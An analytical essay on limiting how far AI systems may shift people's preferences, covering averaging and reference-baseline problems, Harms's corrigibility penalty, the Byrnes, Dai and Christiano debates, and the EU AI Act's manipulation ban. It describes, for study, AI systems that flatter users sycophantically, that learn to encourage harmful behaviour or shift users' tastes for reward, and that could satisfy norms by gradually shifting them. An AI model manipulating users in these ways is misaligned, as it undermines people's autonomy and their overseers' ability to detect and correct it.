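Nobody can observe a person's preferences directly. Kanwal and Tran say a system would have to infer them from what people do and say, and suggest that designers could instead compare the choices people would make in a fixed situation under each policy. They also argue that asking people what they want can change the answer. Frequent measurement could therefore influence people too.

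They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. A single distance has to combine all four, so somebody must decide how much a new taste in videos counts compared with a new attitude to one's family. If both counted equally, many trivial changes could use up the limit, while a serious change might stay within it.

Measurement errors also accumulate. A distance can't be negative, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel when the true gap is zero. If the estimated gap averages 0.05 for a system with no influence, 100 steps use up 5 units of the budget. Page's cumulative detector subtracts an allowance from each deviation for a similar reason, but bounded influence has no such allowance.

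A company could measure its average influence by randomly giving some users the actual system and others the reference version. If the limit of 0.02 is in standard deviations, the trial would need about 40,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. A large company could manage that, but the trial would not show how far the system had moved any particular person.

### How averages can hide influence

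The rule averages before it measures the distance, so opposite shifts cancel. In the example of the woman who wonders whether her manager dislikes her, a sycophantic chatbot makes her 97% sure of whatever she suggests first. If she is equally likely to suggest either answer first, her average confidence that he dislikes her is 50%, the same as without the chatbot, so the rule records no influence.

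Averaging over many users can also hide a large effect on a few, as it could in the field tests of social media feeds. The chatbot that learned to encourage harmful behaviour in a susceptible 2% of simulated users might therefore pass a test based on the average effect.

One remedy would be to compare the whole spread of outcomes under the two policies, which would show that the woman ends up at one extreme or the other. Another would be to set a separate limit for the most affected users. Even then, the rule would be based on a policy's expected effects. Detecting that the system had happened to move someone much further than expected would require monitoring that person individually.

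### Choosing the reference

Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of reference open. They suggest that in some contexts it could be an AI system that intervenes as little as possible, and that in education it could be a human tutor. This choice can determine whether a system's influence is judged too large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pupil's interest in mathematics after a year would be 0.2 without help, 0.55 with a human tutor and 0.6 with an AI tutor. The AI tutor's influence is 0.4 measured against no help, but only 0.05 measured against the human tutor.

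A company might naturally use the previous version of its product as the reference. The baseline would then move with each release, which is the same weakness as testing each ChatGPT update only against the one before.

A baseline can be chosen honestly and still be a bad one. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is a poor standard if someone is already heading towards addiction or violence. A system that helped a man stop drinking might move him far from what he would otherwise have wanted, and the rule would count this against the system. Carroll's *safe shifts* have the same weakness, since they also depend on somebody choosing which changes to trust.

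### Comparing with an AI system that does nothing

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, used the simplest reference point in 2024 while trying to define an AI system that stays under its principal's control. He compared the principal's values with what they would be if the system did nothing, and penalised any difference. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, explains in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that this was a stopgap, because Harms didn't know how to define the difference between good counsel and manipulation. His formula therefore discouraged both. Harms acknowledged that it would discourage a system even from talking about the history of philosophy.

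Harms's penalty is also weaker than a cap. His formula multiplies the increase in power that the system gives its principal by a number from 0 to 1 for how similar the principal's values remain. If a plan doubles the gain in power from 1 to 2 but reduces similarity from 1 to 0.6, the score rises from 1 to 1.2, so the system would accept the change in values. Harms has since abandoned the formula because of a serious error in how it measured power.

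Doing nothing is a strange standard for measuring influence over long periods. People whose AI system did nothing would probably replace it, and the replacement might change their values. The original system would then score better by causing the same change itself. Similarly, if a cult would have recruited the principal had the system done nothing, the reference course includes the recruitment, so the formula penalises the system for preventing it.

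Harms suggested comparing the system with one that does nothing for a short time, perhaps a minute. A one-minute pause wouldn't lead anyone to replace an AI system or join a cult, so this deals with both problems. But it creates a moving baseline. A system that shifts someone's values by 0.01 a day shifts them by only about 0.000007 in a minute. Every comparison would look harmless, even after 100 days, when the total shift had reached 1.0.

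### True information also changes what people want

Byrnes thinks the stopgap is worse than Harms admits, because even straightforward facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied by distinguishing plans from *terminal values*, the things someone wants for their own sake. His rule would let a system tell him that a shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it should stop the system from changing how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then added a note to his essay saying he might have overstated the point.

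The reply works for the shop example but less well for the pig example. Suppose a woman learns how farms keep pigs and gives up pork. She may say she always opposed cruelty and has only now discovered where it happens, so she has changed her plans but not her values. Her brother may say she has come to care about animals. They agree about what she now eats and why, so looking more closely at her behaviour is unlikely to settle who is right.

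A cap has to either count or exempt changes in values that come from learning true facts. If it counts them, an AI system that had reached its limit might have to refuse a truthful answer to someone who asked about farming. If it exempts them, the system could change a person's values a lot by choosing which true facts to mention. Harms said that one of his worries was an AI system that warps his values by telling him a series of facts. Exempting only the facts a person asks for would help, but the system could still influence their questions.

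Byrnes considers another reference point, which is what a person would conclude after unlimited time to think in good conditions. By this standard, a system counsels the person when it moves them towards that conclusion and manipulates them when it moves them away. He doubts that such a conclusion always exists, because someone with unlimited time might go mad, and he doesn't know how to train a system to aim for it.

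Another approach would ignore the distance and require that the system have no goal for what people end up wanting. Byrnes agrees that this fits how we usually think about manipulation but objects that such a system would be a poor teacher. To explain something unfamiliar, it has to notice where people are confused and keep trying until they understand, and changing what people believe often changes what they want. One reader proposed that the system should aim for people to understand its arguments fully, without aiming for them to agree. Good teachers do much the same, though they still choose which arguments to teach.

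Byrnes suspects that no precise definition of manipulation will be useful for making AI systems safe. He worries that a system with a strong goal and a duty to respect social norms could satisfy both by gradually shifting the norms towards the goal, while treating its influence as helpful advice. A cap on how far a person's wants move from a reference point would at least apply however the system classified its influence. But a cap for each person might not stop a shift in norms, because the people and institutions that set the reference point could be changing too.

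### Dai and Christiano on small errors that grow

Two AI safety researchers also disagreed in 2018 about the choice between a person's earlier and current values, while discussing *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018). A *corrigible* system is, roughly, one that helps its user and keeps the user in control. Armstrong imagined a billionaire with only vague ideas about charity who asks his valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could lead him towards almost any view without contradicting anything he already believed. Armstrong argued that forbidding particular techniques is pointless if a system can get the same result through a gentle and enjoyable conversation, and that we would have to judge the outcome.

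Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thought we could judge the system's aim instead. He would ask a system what it was trying to achieve. If it answered that it was trying to get him to believe something, he would tell it to stop, and a corrigible system would. Lying would be a more blatant failure and easier to discover, because the system would have to keep its answers consistent under further questions.

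Wei Dai replied with a case in which a system tells its user that he should probably value something he doesn't value now. It offers to explain the main arguments on both sides and answers every question honestly. But it gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument, and its effort to be clear also makes it very convincing. The user could accept a mistaken value without noticing anything wrong, because the system is open about its aim and the error is in its judgement.

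Dai then asked whether the system should answer to the original user or the current one. Christiano chose the current user, because he expected a roughly corrigible system to accept that user's corrections and so become more corrigible. Dai objected that the system can change the user who is supposed to correct it. He feared that even small errors in its understanding of how people want their values to develop could "snowball into large amounts of value drift".

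Suppose a system's errors move its user by 0.01 in the first month. If the errors continue at the same size and in the same direction, the total after 100 months is 1.0. If each shift also makes the user more receptive, so that the next one is 2% larger, the total is about 3.1. A system that overvalues one kind of argument would tend to err in the same direction each time.

Christiano answered that he wanted the system to influence people's values in the way they wanted, so that they would be no worse off than if they had reflected without it. He didn't expect any system to rule out moral error, but he thought one could be cautious about irreversible commitments and the risk of drift, as a careful person would be. Dai doubted that this caution would work if other fields were advancing very fast. He also pointed out that many people have little idea how they want their values to develop, which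 would leave much of the choice to the system.

Christiano and Dai agreed that protecting people from this kind of drift was an open problem, separate from making a system corrigible. Christiano gave it a significantly lower priority. He thought it plausible that schooling, new kinds of work, weaker family ties and declining religion had changed people's values over the last few centuries, in ways they hadn't endorsed, more than AI would. Dai expected AI systems to eventually mediate most or all human conversation, and so to have a much greater effect than any other change in communications technology.

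Dai's objection to using the current user as the standard seems right, because that standard moves as the user changes. A cap on the total gap between what the user wants and some reference point would limit how far errors could take someone before anyone corrected them. The reference could be Christiano's standard, which is what the user would come to want by reflecting without the system. But the cap would then stop good guidance at the same distance as bad guidance, and somebody would still have to estimate where unaided reflection would have led.

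### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act sets no limit on how far a system may change someone, but it bans some harmful manipulation. *Article 5* covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, a summary from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that all these conditions must be met together.

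The phrase about a decision people would not otherwise have made sets a counterfactual baseline for the decision but not for the preferences behind it. Suppose a chatbot spends a year persuading a man that his savings belong in a risky scheme. When he invests, he may understand the terms and be doing what he now wants. A regulator would have to argue that the earlier conversations had impaired his decision, much as Molko and Leal argued about their decision to join the Unification Church.

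The Act's preamble, as published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, says that significant harms include "harms that may be accumulated over time". A regulator could therefore argue that many small losses together amount to significant harm. But the quoted sentence directly follows one about exploiting vulnerable people, such as those in extreme poverty, which a separate ban covers. A company could therefore argue that the quoted sentence doesn't apply to manipulative techniques in general. Passages in the preamble, called recitals, are not binding, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the law, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

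The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) advise regulators on how to apply the ban. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines require a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the technique and a significant reduction in people's ability to make informed and autonomous decisions. This should help with slow cases, because a regulator may not have to identify which message changed someone's mind. The guidelines also count *dark patterns* (designs that trick or pressure users into a choice) as manipulative or deceptive if they are likely to cause significant harm.

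eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission recommends judging each case separately, with attention to its context. That leaves room to consider months of conversations together. But it gives companies no number to stay below, and no duty to measure how far their users have moved.

The ban is harder to apply to slow influence that nobody planned. The article covers systems that have either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a company need not have wanted the distortion. But the word "purposefully" still applies to the techniques. If a company's recommender learned to shift users' tastes because this increased its reward, the company could say that it never chose a manipulative technique. A regulator could answer that training selected the technique because it worked, and this answer would be stronger if the company had seen the evidence and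 kept the system running.

National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the ban, and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. To prove slow manipulation, they would need records that link a user's conversations over months and some estimate of what that user would have decided without the system. The company probably holds most of those records and is best placed to run the comparison with a reference group.
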